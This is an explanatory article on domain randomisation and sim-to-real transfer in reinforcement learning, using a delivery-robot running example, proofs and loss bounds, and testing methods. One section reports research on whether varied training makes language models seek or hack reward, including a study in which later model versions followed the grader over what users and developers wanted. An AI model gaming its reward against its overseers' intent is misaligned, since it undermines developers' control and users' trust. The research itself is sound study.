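*Automatic domain randomisation* adapts q(θ) with a much simpler rule. Training starts with narrow ranges, close to a nominal simulator, and widens each one whenever the policy performs well enough within the current range. According to He and Xu, the method extended earlier work on a robot hand with 24 joint movements to handling a physical Rubik's Cube in 2019. *ADEPT* (2026), a study of dexterous robots, uses the same idea when training a policy to insert pegs. It extends the ranges as the success rate passes a threshold, until the object's mass varies from 0.5 to 3 times the nominal value and its friction from 0.5 to 1.2.

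The widening rule depends on what the policy can handle and does not use p(θ). Suppose the delivery robot trains with friction drawn uniformly from a range that has widened to between 0.1 and 0.6, and that any value below 0.2 is as slippery as ice. A fifth of the training floors are then slippery, ten times the true share, so the cautious speed has the best average return in training. The engineer can avoid this by widening the range only as a warm-up and finishing training with draws from p(θ).

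*Active domain randomisation* searches for the settings that are most difficult or informative for the current policy, as *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) explains. This can find weaknesses in fewer episodes than random draws. But searching only for difficult settings moves the objective towards the worst case, so in the loading hall it would soon simulate mostly ice.

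Two methods from robotics use real trials to correct q(θ). According to He and Xu, SimOpt adjusts the distribution until simulated motion matches recorded motion, and needs no rewards from the real robot. BayRn uses Bayesian optimisation to find the distribution that, when used for training, produces the policy with the highest return on the real robot. It resembles FPO, except that it scores each distribution by this real return instead of a simulated average over p(θ).

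The 2026 method of He, Tian and colleagues, described earlier, also favours scenarios in which the current policy is likely to fail. Policies trained with it failed less often than policies trained on random scenarios. The method resamples the data to roughly restore the original frequencies, so favouring difficult scenarios changes the objective much less than it would if training selected scenarios by difficulty alone.

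Other recent work changes the policy's structure instead of the distribution. *ADARL* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on models sampled near an estimated one and adjusts the policy's *rank*, roughly the number of independent patterns that its weight matrix can represent. The rank must be high enough for the policy to express the responses that varied dynamics require, but too high a rank makes it sensitive to noise. On simulated robots, the method outperformed fixed-rank policies and earlier robust methods.

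To address the instability of training over wide parameter ranges, Yonezawa and colleagues keep a controller designed on the nominal model and add a neural network that makes only limited corrections to its commands. With this design, the system behaves reasonably even before the network is trained. They note that a larger network and more data could also make wide ranges manageable, but the network might then not fit on a car's embedded processor. In simulations with several training runs, the combination's performance varied less than that of the nominal controller or the randomised network alone. The nominal simulator is therefore useful even when the goal is the best average performance.

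### Side effects of varied training

Variation during training also affects which strategies a network learns. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right end of every level. It learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin during training would have made that shortcut fail, which is a good argument for randomisation.

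Some language model researchers worry that varied training environments may also strengthen unwanted general strategies. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

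Meinke, one of the paper's co-authors, defines a reward-seeking model in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) as one that reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions that the designers didn't intend. A model can seek reward without hacking it, for example by deciding not to cheat on a programming test only because a grader would probably notice.

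Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains the prediction by suggesting that training may reinforce a widely applicable way of thinking in more situations. For example, suppose there is enough compute for 20 updates, and each update doubles the relative frequency of every strategy that succeeds. A trick that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as common as reward-seeking. If all 20 updates use that environment, both strategies succeed every time and the trick stays 1,000 times as common. If the updates cover 20 environments, each with its own trick, each trick doubles once while reward-seeking doubles 20 times. Reward-seeking ends up about 500 times as common as any one trick.

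This calculation assumes that reward-seeking succeeds everywhere and that practice in one environment carries over fully to the others. *Physics of RL* uses a more careful toy model and also finds that enough variety of environments makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even when it is very unlikely at the start. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, puts the number of environments used to train language-model agents at about a million, so the variety is already large.

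The argument applies less directly to domain randomisation for robots, which usually varies the physics and keeps the reward rule the same. A quadruped controller with 48 inputs also has no information about a grader. The general strategy that varied training favours in robots is more likely to be something like keeping a wider margin of balance.

Evidence from language models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each that its grader would reward one behaviour while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both experiments varied the amount of reinforcement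 learning, not the number of environments, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

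## Policies that infer the parameters while acting

A policy that uses evidence about θ, such as wheels spinning on ice, can drive the delivery robot at different speeds on different floors.

A robot that knew whether the floor was dry or icy would drive fast on dry floors and cautiously on ice. Its average return would be 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 50 = 99, compared with 84.2 for the moderate speed. Suppose the robot can test its grip by braking briefly at the start of each trip, which lowers the return by 2 points. If the test were always right, the robot would average 97. If the test missed 5% of icy floors, the average would be about 92, because the robot would occasionally drive fast on ice. If it missed more than about 10%, driving fast would be too risky even when the test indicated a dry floor.

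The policy that maximises J(π) generally depends on the *history*, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* describes domain randomisation as a *latent Markov decision process*, in which the simulator draws one environment at the start of each episode and the agent doesn't observe which one. If the agent knew the environment, its best action would depend only on the current state and the time left. Because it doesn't, earlier observations also help by indicating which environment it is in.

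Engineers give the policy a list of recent observations or use a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. Access to the history can't lower the best achievable average return, since a policy can ignore it, but it can make a good policy harder to find.

### Two systems that need a rule with memory

A small example from Fujinami and colleagues' 2026 paper, mentioned earlier, shows what memory adds. The state follows

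x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t),

where a is either 1.1 or −1.1. A memoryless linear rule u(t) = k·x(t) multiplies the state by a + k at every step, so the state shrinks only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. That requires k between −2.1 and −0.1 when a = 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 when a = −1.1. No k satisfies both.

The rule u(t) = −0.21·x(t−1), which uses the previous state instead of the current one, stabilises both systems. The state then follows

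x(t+1) = a·x(t) − 0.21·x(t−1),

and it dies away if both roots of z² − az + 0.21 = 0 are smaller than 1 in size. The roots are about 0.85 and 0.25 for a = 1.1, and −0.85 and −0.25 for a = −1.1.

The rule works because, without control, the state is multiplied by a² = 1.21 over two steps, whether a is positive or negative. The policy can therefore tell which way to push from the previous state, but not from the current state alone.

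This rule has memory, but it is still a single compromise because it doesn't estimate which system it is controlling. Suppose every step adds noise with variance 1 and has a cost of x² + u². The best rule that uses only x(t−1) has a gain of about −0.45 and an average cost of 3.55. When a is known, the lowest average cost is 1.77. No fixed linear rule can get below 2.21 on average, however long its memory, because its response to each new disturbance doesn't change as evidence about a accumulates. A policy that estimates the sign of a and then switches to the right gain can approach 1.77 over a long run.

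Some systems require a nonlinear policy. Fujinami and colleagues give the example x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) plus noise, where b is either 1.1 or −1.1, so the direction in which a command moves the state is initially unknown. No linear controller stabilises both versions, even with memory. For a controller that uses a weighted sum of past states, stability requires the characteristic polynomial to be positive at z = 1. Its value there is −b times the sum of the gains, which can't be positive for both signs of b. A nonlinear policy can apply one command, measure which way the state moves, and choose the next command accordingly.

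Such a push both controls the system and tests it. Control theorists have studied this combination since the 1960s as *dual control*. Fujinami and colleagues note that finding the best policy is generally intractable if the policy can depend on the history in any way, so they restrict the search to linear rules that use a fixed number of past states.

### Searching for a rule with memory

Fujinami and colleagues extend their 2025 proof to such rules, showing that gradient descent reaches the lowest average cost over a fixed sample of systems. The search has to start from a rule that stabilises every sampled system at no more than eight times the lowest average cost. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the lowest average cost grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

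The systems must again be very similar. One of the theorem's conditions limits the difference between any two systems to 1/(54hJ⁵), where h is the number of states the rule uses and J is the highest of the systems' individual best costs. With h = 2 and J = 1.77, the limit is about 0.0005. The two values of a differ by 2.2, which is more than 4,000 times the limit, and other conditions are stricter.

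Systems this similar don't need memory for stability, because the best memoryless rule for any one of them also stabilises the others. The limit also tightens as the memory length h grows, even though longer memory makes it possible to stabilise more varied systems. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't fully capture the benefit of memory in their own example. The theorem does show that gradient descent can handle the more complicated search that memory creates.

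Their algorithm finds a starting rule by lengthening the memory only when necessary:

1. Start with a memoryless rule that does nothing, and discount future costs heavily enough to keep the average cost finite.
2. Improve the rule by gradient descent, then discount a little less.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is no discounting left.
4. If the discount factor γ stops rising before it reaches 1, let the rule use one more past state and start again.

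In the example with a = ±1.1, a memoryless rule can't get past γ = 1/1.21, or about 0.83, which shows that the rule needs memory.

Fujinami and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten pendulums with masses and lengths drawn from between 0.5 and 5. The cost began to fall substantially once the rule used five states. They also tried a more general controller with its own internal state on a system with a = ±2. This controller could represent every rule of the simpler kind, but its training was unstable and it ended with a higher cost.

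### How much a randomised policy can lose

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* gives three bounds on how much return a policy with memory loses by not knowing θ. They assume that the policy has the highest average return over equally likely simulators and that one of those simulators matches the real system. The earlier comparison of uniform and fitted training distributions used one of these bounds.

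A policy with memory can stop losing return once it has learned enough about the parameters. For example, suppose a machine has two buttons, only one of which gives a point per press, and each is equally likely to be the right one. Over an episode of 1,000 presses, a memoryless policy averages 500 points, 500 fewer than if it knew the right button. A policy with memory tries one button, switches if it gets no point, and loses at most one point.

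The bounds require that, in every simulator, an agent that chooses its actions well can get from any state to any other within D steps on average. This rules out irreversible mistakes. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of steps H, which is the worst possible rate. The delivery robot violates the assumption because a crash ends the episode, so the bounds do not cover a robot that can learn about ice only by sliding into a wall.

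Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

| Simulators | Bound on the lost return |
|---|---|
| M clearly different ones | D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| M that may be hard to tell apart | D · √(M³H log(MH)) |
| Infinitely many | D · √(dH log(HN)) / ν + Lε |

S is the number of states. Simulators are "clearly different" if, for any two of them, some action in some state leads to next-state probabilities that differ by at least δ in total. In that case, the policy can identify the real system early, and the bound grows only with (log H)³. If the simulators may be nearly identical, the bound grows with √H, so the loss per step still shrinks towards zero. No policy can avoid this √H growth, because for any policy some set of M simulators causes a loss of order √(DMH). The upper bound may overstate the dependence on M, since it grows as M<sup>1.5</sup> while the lower bound grows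 only as √M.

The proof of the first bound uses a hypothetical policy that tests the states and actions on which the simulators differ, eliminates simulators until one remains, and then acts optimally for it. If this policy loses at most C in every simulator, the policy with the best average return loses at most C on average, and so at most MC on the real system, as explained earlier.

In the third bound, ν is the probability of drawing a simulator within distance ε of the real one, L measures how fast the return changes with that distance, and d and N measure how complex the set of simulators is. The bound divides by ν, so it is very weak when there are many parameters. If being within ε means being within a tenth of the range for each of ten independent parameters, ν is 10⁻¹⁰.

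The other bounds are also loose at realistic sizes. With ten simulators and δ = 0.1, the factor M³/δ⁴ is ten million. The theory also assumes that training finds the best history-dependent policy, which no practical algorithm guarantees. So the bounds explain why memory and varied training work together, but they don't predict how well a particular policy will transfer.

### Five experiments on a genetic circuit

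Kobiela, Oyarzún and Gutmann (2026), in *Sequential Design of Genetic Circuits Under Uncertainty With Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies that adapt from one laboratory experiment to the next. A genetic circuit is a set of genes that engineers put into a cell to perform a function. The environment parameters are the reaction rates that affect the circuit's behaviour, which vary between laboratories. Before each of the five experiments in an episode, the policy receives all earlier designs and results and proposes the next design.

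Training uses domain randomisation and maximises the total reward over the five experiments. The policy learns to map the history directly to a design without calculating a posterior for θ, so almost all the computing takes place before the first experiment. An engineer who refitted the model after every result would have to wait for the calculation each time.

In the simpler task, the policy sets how strongly *E. coli* bacteria activate a foreign gene. Too little activation yields little protein, and too much overloads the cell. The policy has no data at first, so it always starts with the same compromise and then adjusts. Over 1,000 simulated values of θ, its yields were close to the best possible in the last three experiments. It also tended to produce more protein than Bayesian optimisation at every step. Much of this advantage comes from prior knowledge, because Bayesian optimisation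 chose its first design at random and used the biological model only to set up its Gaussian process.

The harder task was to make three genes that repress one another in a ring oscillate at a chosen frequency. It had four unknown parameters, and random molecular events made repeated runs differ. Kobiela and colleagues also trained a single-experiment policy to maximise the average reward over the prior. The adaptive policy's first design performed about as well as this policy. Across 100 test values of θ, the adaptive policy's mean and median rewards then improved at every step, which suggests that it was adapting to each θ.

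Kobiela and colleagues compared the adaptive policy with four *oracles*, policies that each trained on one known value of θ. The adaptive policy came close to the oracle at the centre of the parameter range, at a point on its boundary and at one corner, but did clearly worse at another corner. They suggest that training included too few similar cases there. With four parameters, a neighbourhood around a corner has a sixteenth of the volume of one around the centre. That can't be the whole explanation, because the corner where the policy did well has the same disadvantage. Even the oracles didn't always produce a working oscillator, so some of the remaining shortfall comes from the circuit rather than from not knowing θ.

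All the experiments were simulated, with θ drawn from the training distribution or chosen within its range. They don't show what the policy would do if a real cell behaved in a way that no θ describes. As in training, θ stayed fixed for all five experiments.

### When the parameter shifts

A policy trained with parameters that stay fixed within each episode learns to weigh old evidence as heavily as new. Suppose the delivery robot gets one wheel reading per metre, "slip" or "grip". Slips make up 80% of readings on ice and 20% on a dry floor, so each slip multiplies the odds of ice by four and each grip divides them by four. Using the earlier break-even probability as a rough guide, the robot should drive fast once grips outnumber slips by two.

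After 50 metres of dry floor, the robot's wheels have typically gripped 30 more times than they have slipped. If the robot then drives onto ice, they slip about six more times than they grip every ten metres. A policy trained on floors that never change will keep driving fast for nearly 50 more metres, because in its training, 50 metres of good grip always meant the floor was dry.

When a simulator draws θ once per episode, the average uncertainty about θ cannot rise as observations accumulate. Early in the episode, the policy acts cautiously across many values of θ, but later it specialises to its estimate and loses that robustness. Mueller and colleagues call this *vanishing ambiguity*.

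An experiment with the investor from the earlier example, who doesn't know an asset's average return, shows the effect. One policy was trained on fixed average returns and another on average returns that drifted. In the test, the average return was high for the first half of the episode and then turned negative. By the switch, the policy trained on fixed values held almost as large a position as an investor who knew the true average return, and it had earned more than the other policy. It then reduced its position so slowly that it finished well behind.

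Policies trained on worst-case objectives can also specialise and react slowly. Mueller and colleagues found this when they trained a policy to minimise its largest shortfall over a range of fixed average returns. Maximising the lowest utility over the same range prevents specialisation, but if the range includes zero, the investor never invests.

Removing the policy's memory would also keep it uncertain about the parameters, but would make it less able to adapt to changing conditions. A trader who sees only the current price can't tell when the market has become volatile, and so may hedge too little when hedging matters most.

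### Keeping some uncertainty in the simulator

Mueller and colleagues change the simulator so that uncertainty about θ doesn't fade simply because time passes, a property they call *stationary ambiguity*. At every step t, the observations so far imply a probability distribution for the current parameter θₜ. The random behaviour of these distributions must be the same at every stage of the episode. Uncertainty can still rise in a turbulent market and fall in a calm one.

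The simplest method redraws θ from p(θ) with probability α at each step and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This is ordinary domain randomisation when α = 0, while α = 1 redraws θ at every step, which makes past observations useless and the simulated system unrealistic. Mueller and colleagues mostly used α = 0.01, so about 53% of their 64-step episodes contained no redraw. They also had the policy observe the system for a while before acting, because otherwise θ would be unusually uncertain at the start of every episode.

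If the loading hall's simulator redrew the floor with a 1% chance per metre, the estimated probability of ice would never fall below 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% just before a reading. Two slips in a row would then make the robot slow down, even after a long dry stretch. But on a dry floor, two consecutive readings have a 4% chance of both being slips, so the robot would also slow down unnecessarily more often.

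Ambiguity about θ can meet the definition of stationary and still give no protection. If θ never changes and the policy has enough observations to determine it exactly, the uncertainty stays at zero.

### Hedging tests

The main experiments concern *hedging*. A bank that has sold a contract whose payout depends on a share price trades the share to offset its possible losses. The right trades depend on the share's volatility (how much its price fluctuates), which the bank doesn't know. Mueller and colleagues trained two recurrent policies on the same distribution of volatilities, one with the volatility fixed for each episode and one with it occasionally redrawn. Each policy received 64 days of prices and then traded for 64 days. The objective was an average of losses that gives larger losses more weight.

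| Test | Trained with fixed volatility | Trained with redraws |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with fixed volatility | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| Simulator with redraws | 10.19 | 10.15 |
| Shift that most favours redraws | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| Case that most favours fixed volatility | 5.42 | 5.93 |

Lower numbers are better. Over a whole simulator, the two policies' average scores differ by less than half a per cent, because large shifts are rare even with redraws, so the averages alone give an engineer almost no reason to prefer either policy. Redraws cut the risk by 9% in the case that most favours them and raise it by 9% in the opposite case. In absolute terms, the reduction is almost three times as large as the increase, because it comes when losses are high. The policy trained with redraws does worse mainly when volatility stays low throughout.

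Mueller and colleagues also trained small networks to estimate volatility from each policy's internal memory. When volatility jumped from 0.1 to 0.3, the estimate from the policy trained with redraws moved quickly and became less certain, while the other policy's estimate moved slowly and its uncertainty stayed low.

They then tested both methods on historical prices of the companies that were in the S&P 100 at the end of 2015. They fitted the distribution of volatilities to prices from 2006 to 2015 and tested the policies on prices from 2016 to 2025, with ten types of contract. On four types, all the methods did about equally well, with the fixed-volatility policy slightly ahead. On the other six, the policy trained with redraws had the lowest risk, often by a substantial margin. It was again the best overall in the 10% of periods when volatility changed most. In those periods, a simple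 formula based on recent volatility beat the fixed-volatility policy on five of the ten contract types.

The test periods overlap and many shares move together, so the ten years contain far fewer independent cases than test periods. Mueller and colleagues also trained each policy only once. Retraining the fixed-volatility policy every day on recent prices would probably have narrowed the gap, but testing this would have taken too much computing.

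### Which parameters should change during an episode

Mueller and colleagues recommend stationary ambiguity mainly for processes that the policy can't influence, such as share prices or customer demand. It is less suitable for a robot exploring a new room, because the robot can choose actions that reveal the layout and should become less uncertain as it explores.

The same robot can have both kinds of parameter. The delivery robot's mass stays the same for a whole trip unless it picks up or drops a parcel, so the simulator should draw it once per episode and let the policy learn it. Patches of ice can begin or end halfway along the hall, so the simulator should let friction change during the trip, about as often as it changes on real floors. If friction changes too rarely in the simulator, the policy will react late to ice, and if it changes too often, the policy will discard useful evidence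 and drive more slowly than it needs to.

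## Testing the policy and moving it to the real system

A policy's training score usually overestimates its return in deployment, even if the simulator is perfect and p(θ) is right. Testing therefore needs new runs, and their results should show where the policy does badly as well as its average return.

### Why training scores are too high

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect *simulation optimisation bias*. Suppose the engineer samples n settings of θ and finds the policy πₙ with the highest average return on them. Let π* be the policy with the best true average. Averaged over all the samples the engineer might have drawn,

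E[score of πₙ on its sample] ≥ J(π*) ≥ E[J(πₙ)].

The first inequality holds because πₙ scores at least as well as π* on every sample, and the expected sample score of π* equals its true average. The second holds because no policy has a better true average than π*. The engineer's disappointment is the gap between the first and last terms, which can be much larger than the bias, the gap between the first two.

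In the earlier comparison of the three delivery speeds on ten random floors, the fast speed won 82% of the time. The winner's score averages 92.8 over all possible samples, a bias of only 8.6 points relative to the best achievable return of 84.2. But the winner's true return averages 13.4, 79 points lower than its score.

Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias can't grow, on average, as n increases. They also propose a test for whether n is large enough. After training a candidate policy, their algorithm trains several reference policies on fresh settings, starting each from the candidate. It then measures how much each reference outperforms the candidate on that reference's settings. If the upper confidence limit on this advantage is above a chosen threshold, the algorithm increases the number of settings and trains a new candidate.

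This takes a lot of computing. With ten references, each round needs eleven training runs, including the candidate's. If the references are poorly trained, the candidate looks better than it is. The guarantee covers only new settings drawn from the same distribution, so it doesn't protect against a wrong p(θ).

### A test in five steps

A cheaper check is to test the finished policy once, in this order:

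1. Draw new settings from p(θ) and run the policy on them. Settings that helped to train the policy, choose between candidates or decide when to stop training don't count as new.
2. Record the returns separately for each region of θ, such as dry and icy floors, as well as their mean.
3. Run the rare settings deliberately, many times each, and weight each region's average by its probability.
4. Run a policy tuned on the nominal simulator on the same settings, with the same starting states and random disturbances.
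5. Repeat the calculation with other plausible versions of p(θ).

The fifth step takes little extra computation after the second. Once the engineer has an average return for dry floors and another for ice, changing the probability of ice from 2% to 5% or 15% only changes their weights in the overall average. For continuous parameters, the engineer can reweight the existing returns with importance weights.

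Muratore and colleagues show why it is useful to report returns separately for different regions of the parameter space. They tested policies for two laboratory machines, a tilting plate that balances a ball and a cart that balances a pole. In simulation, they varied one parameter at a time and ran 360 episodes at each value, with the same starting states for every policy. The nominal policies lost return as mass, friction or delay moved away from the nominal values. Changing the radius of a motor gear did not affect how the policies compared. EPOpt, which trains on the worst episodes, had a somewhat lower return under nominal conditions but did better in difficult ones, such as low friction. Tests that vary one parameter at a time can miss combinations of values that cause poor performance.

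The nominal policy is a useful baseline because it shows whether averaging was worth the effort. The nominal policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two of their trials on the ball plate (40 per policy) and in every trial on the cart (ten per policy). Most of the policies trained on varied parameters worked on the real machines without further training.

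### How many runs without a failure are enough

Suppose the policy completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 1% after 300 runs without a failure and 0.1% after 3,000. For ten such runs, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

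These bounds can be too weak when failures are severe. If the penalty for a crash is 5,000 points, then after 300 runs without a crash, the average loss from crashes could still be as high as 50 points per delivery, about twice the gap between the moderate and cautious speeds.

Random runs also reveal little about rare settings. About six of 300 random floors are icy, and six runs on ice without a crash only show that the crash rate on ice is below 39%. If 300 deliberate runs on ice also produce no crashes, the bound falls to 1%. Ice occurs 2% of the time, so crashes on ice would then add at most 0.02 percentage points to the overall crash rate.

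The runs must sample the relevant parameter independently. If a robot makes 300 deliveries on one dry day, those runs test only one floor condition. Running the same robot on more days can add floor conditions, but it still tests only one mass.

Physical trials are usually too few to give tight bounds on a policy's success rate. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compares simulated and real success rates for robots that pack a toy or route a rope. Simulating only the starting positions used in the real trials gave wide confidence intervals. Simulating 200 random starting positions gave much narrower intervals and a more stable estimate of how well simulated success predicts real success. But even when its interval is narrow, the simulated success rate can still differ from the real robot's.

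*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated trials with a few real ones to evaluate a policy. In the simplest version, the engineer also simulates each real trial, averages the differences between the real and simulated outcomes, and adds that average to the simulated success rate.

If the true success rate is 80%, an estimate from 25 real trials alone has a standard error of 8 percentage points. If the real and simulated outcomes differ in only 4% of trials, with errors equally common in both directions, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4 points, which would otherwise take 100 real trials. If they differ in more than 16% of trials, this simple correction is less precise than using the real trials alone.

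### Testing with the wrong parameters

A policy that takes a measured parameter as an input also needs to be tested with inaccurate measurements. Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues (2026), in *HypEMBER*, trained five kinds of policy with exact parameter values and then tested them with random errors of up to 40% in the parameter, the sensor readings or both. The two tasks were calming a chaotic wave and steering a particle through a swirling flow. Performance usually dropped sharply somewhere between 10% and 30% error.

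The best method also changed. The table gives returns from one episode of the wave task, where higher (less negative) is better.

| Method | Exact parameter | Parameter with 30% error |
|---|---|---|
| HypeRL, one policy that adapts its weights to the parameter | −52.6 | −66.7 |
| HypEMBER, several such policies combined | −53.6 | −61.1 |
| SUNRISE, several ordinary policies combined | −59.4 | −73.7 |

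An engineer who tested only with exact values would have chosen HypeRL, although a single episode is weak evidence for any ranking.

A policy that is insensitive to parameter errors isn't necessarily a good one. On the wave task, these errors hardly affected a fifth method, which uses a simple polynomial as its policy. Botteghi and colleagues found that the policy had learned to give the parameter almost no weight, so its returns were stable but mediocre.

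### Checking only the critical moments

Simulating a whole episode at thousands of parameter settings can take too long if a robot has to check a plan just before acting. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the whole episode once, at nominal values, and then repeating only its riskiest moments at other settings.

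They tested this in a simulation of two robot arms passing a box from one to the other, with the box's mass and friction unknown. The method has four steps:

1. Simulate the episode at nominal values and calculate, at each moment, how close the box is to slipping and the motors are to their torque limits. A score of 0 is safe and 1 is the limit.
2. Pick the moments with the highest scores. Here they were the lift towards the handover point and the moment when the second arm stopped the box from dropping after the handover.
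3. Repeat one time step from each of these moments for 48 × 48 = 2,304 combinations of mass and friction.
4. Average the scores, weighted by p(θ), and reject the plan if either average reaches 0.75.

The averages were 0.733 for slipping and 0.781 for the motors, so the method rejected the plan. Johansson and colleagues then imitated a cautious test lift by replacing p(θ) with a narrower distribution. The averages fell to 0.319 and 0.367, and the plan passed.

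If only one time step in a thousand needs checking, the method could cover about a million combinations in the computing time of a thousand full episodes. But each check starts from the state reached in the nominal run, so it misses cases where a heavy box would have slipped earlier. Johansson and colleagues recommend more full runs when the nominal values may be far from the truth.

Averaging the scores can also hide failures. If a plan has a 20% chance of scoring 1, which means reaching the limit, and an 80% chance of scoring 0.5, its average is 0.6 and it passes. Reporting the probability of reaching the limit alongside the average would fix this. Johansson and colleagues say their method gives no absolute guarantee of safety.

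### Five faults and how to recognise them

A disappointing test result can have several causes, which call for different repairs.

| Fault | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges too narrow | Returns fall just outside the training range, and values fitted to real motion lie near or beyond its edge | Widen or move the range |
| Ranges too wide | Returns vary little across settings but are well below those of policies tuned to each setting | Measure the parameter and narrow its range |
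| Rare event unseen | Random test runs look fine, but deliberate runs of a rare setting go very badly | Simulate the event more often and weight the results |
| Catastrophe priced wrongly | Real returns match the simulator, but the robot crashes more often than its owner accepts, or is needlessly slow | Change the penalty and retrain |
| Effect missing from the simulator | The policy fails on the real machine, and no setting of θ reproduces the recorded motion | Add the effect, or train partly on the real machine |

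A policy that worked in simulation can fail on the machine because the training range for θ was too narrow or because the simulator's equations leave out an effect. Fitting θ to the recorded motion helps to tell these causes apart. If a value outside the training range fits well, the range was probably too narrow. If no value fits, the equations are probably missing something.

Muratore and colleagues suspected that the nominal policy failed on the ball plate because of a wrong friction value. They suggest checking this by training nominal policies at several friction values and, if all fail, moving on to the next parameter. They add that this quickly becomes too slow, so fitting the recorded motion first would usually be more practical.

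A wrong crash penalty is the hardest of these faults to find by simulation, because the simulator uses the same penalty as the training. The engineer should therefore report how often crashes occur as well as the average return. The operator can then judge the crash rate, and the engineer can recalculate each policy's score with twice the penalty without running the policy again.

### Why averaging can't be relied on for missing effects

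J(π) leaves out any effect that no setting of θ can produce, and this can change which policy is best. Suppose loose mats in the loading hall reduce the moderate speed's return by 30 points per delivery but don't affect the cautious speed. The moderate speed's true average is then 54.2 instead of 84.2, and the cautious speed, at 59.8, is the better choice. If the engineer changed the probability of ice in a simulator without mats, they could end up choosing the cautious speed, but only by accident.

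Training on varied simulators sometimes helps a policy cope with something they leave out. EPOpt's hopper, for instance, coped with unfamiliar torso masses. But the search can also make an omission more harmful because, as Muratore and colleagues point out, an optimiser uses any flaw in the simulated physics that raises the score. For example, if none of the simulators includes motor heating, a policy can run the motors at full torque in all of them. Varying mass and friction doesn't discourage this, because the flaw is the same at every setting.

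On the physical cart-pole, all the policies did noticeably worse than in simulation, including those trained on varied parameters. Muratore and colleagues suspected the cause was a badly worn plastic gear, which their simulator didn't model. The physical hexapod also covered less distance than in simulation, whether or not its gait allowed for leg damage.

Once engineers identify an effect, they can add it to the simulator and treat its size as another entry in θ. The policy search then averages return over it, as it does over the other uncertain parameters.

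### Simulators judged by the policies they produce

When a simulator is itself a neural network fitted to recorded data, the fitting method also decides which errors remain. Standard methods minimise the average error in predicting the next state. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that this is the wrong target, because a policy search may seek out the few states where the predictions are bad. They propose choosing the simulator that minimises

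max over π of |real return of π − simulated return of π|.

By this measure, a simulator can ignore details that don't affect the return. Their example is a television showing static in the background. Predicting the static would use much of the network's capacity without improving the policy.

Trying every policy is impossible, so Dann and colleagues use an upper bound on the gap. They train a second policy in the real environment and reward it for reaching states where the simulator predicts badly. They then use the data it collects in the next fit and repeat the process.

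In a first experiment on five simulated machines, this reduced prediction error in sensitive conditions, such as ground contact, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2 compared with standard fitting. For a pendulum, error in sensitive conditions fell from 0.178 to 0.081 but average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, so an engineer who judged simulators by average error would have picked the one that was worse in sensitive conditions.

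In a second experiment, Dann and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators and then ran them in the original environment. Policies from their simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while policies from a standard simulator failed on three. The "real" environment was another simulation, and each method could collect a million steps of data from it. On a physical machine, a policy that steers toward poorly predicted states could cause damage.

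Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a similar aim for supply-chain simulators in *Sim2Act*. They observe that a tiny error in predicted reward can reverse the ranking of two actions, so they give more weight in training to actions whose outcomes the simulator predicts badly. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 93.52% on one data set compared with 93.51% for an earlier method. The weighting could still improve decisions, but this result doesn't show that it does. The weights also depend on the size of the errors, not directly on whether they change the ranking.

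### Choosing between simulated and physical trials

Paul and colleagues take a different approach to missing effects and let the policy search use the real machine when the simulator isn't informative enough. Their method, TALOQ (transferable ALOQ), gives ALOQ's Gaussian process a third input that marks each trial as simulated or physical. A long lengthscale for this input means that simulated and physical returns agree closely, so the simulator is good.

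Each iteration follows ALOQ's steps, but with the average return on the physical machine as the objective. After choosing a policy and before choosing θ, TALOQ decides where to run the trial:

1. Calculate γ, the reduction in the variance of the policy's average from the best simulated trial, divided by the reduction from the best physical trial.
2. Simulate if γ is greater than a chosen number k between 0 and 1. Otherwise, use the physical machine.

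It makes the same decision before re-testing the leading policy. The article's algorithm box reverses the rule in step 2. The version above comes from the text, and only that version fits the text's explanation that a larger k leads to more physical trials.

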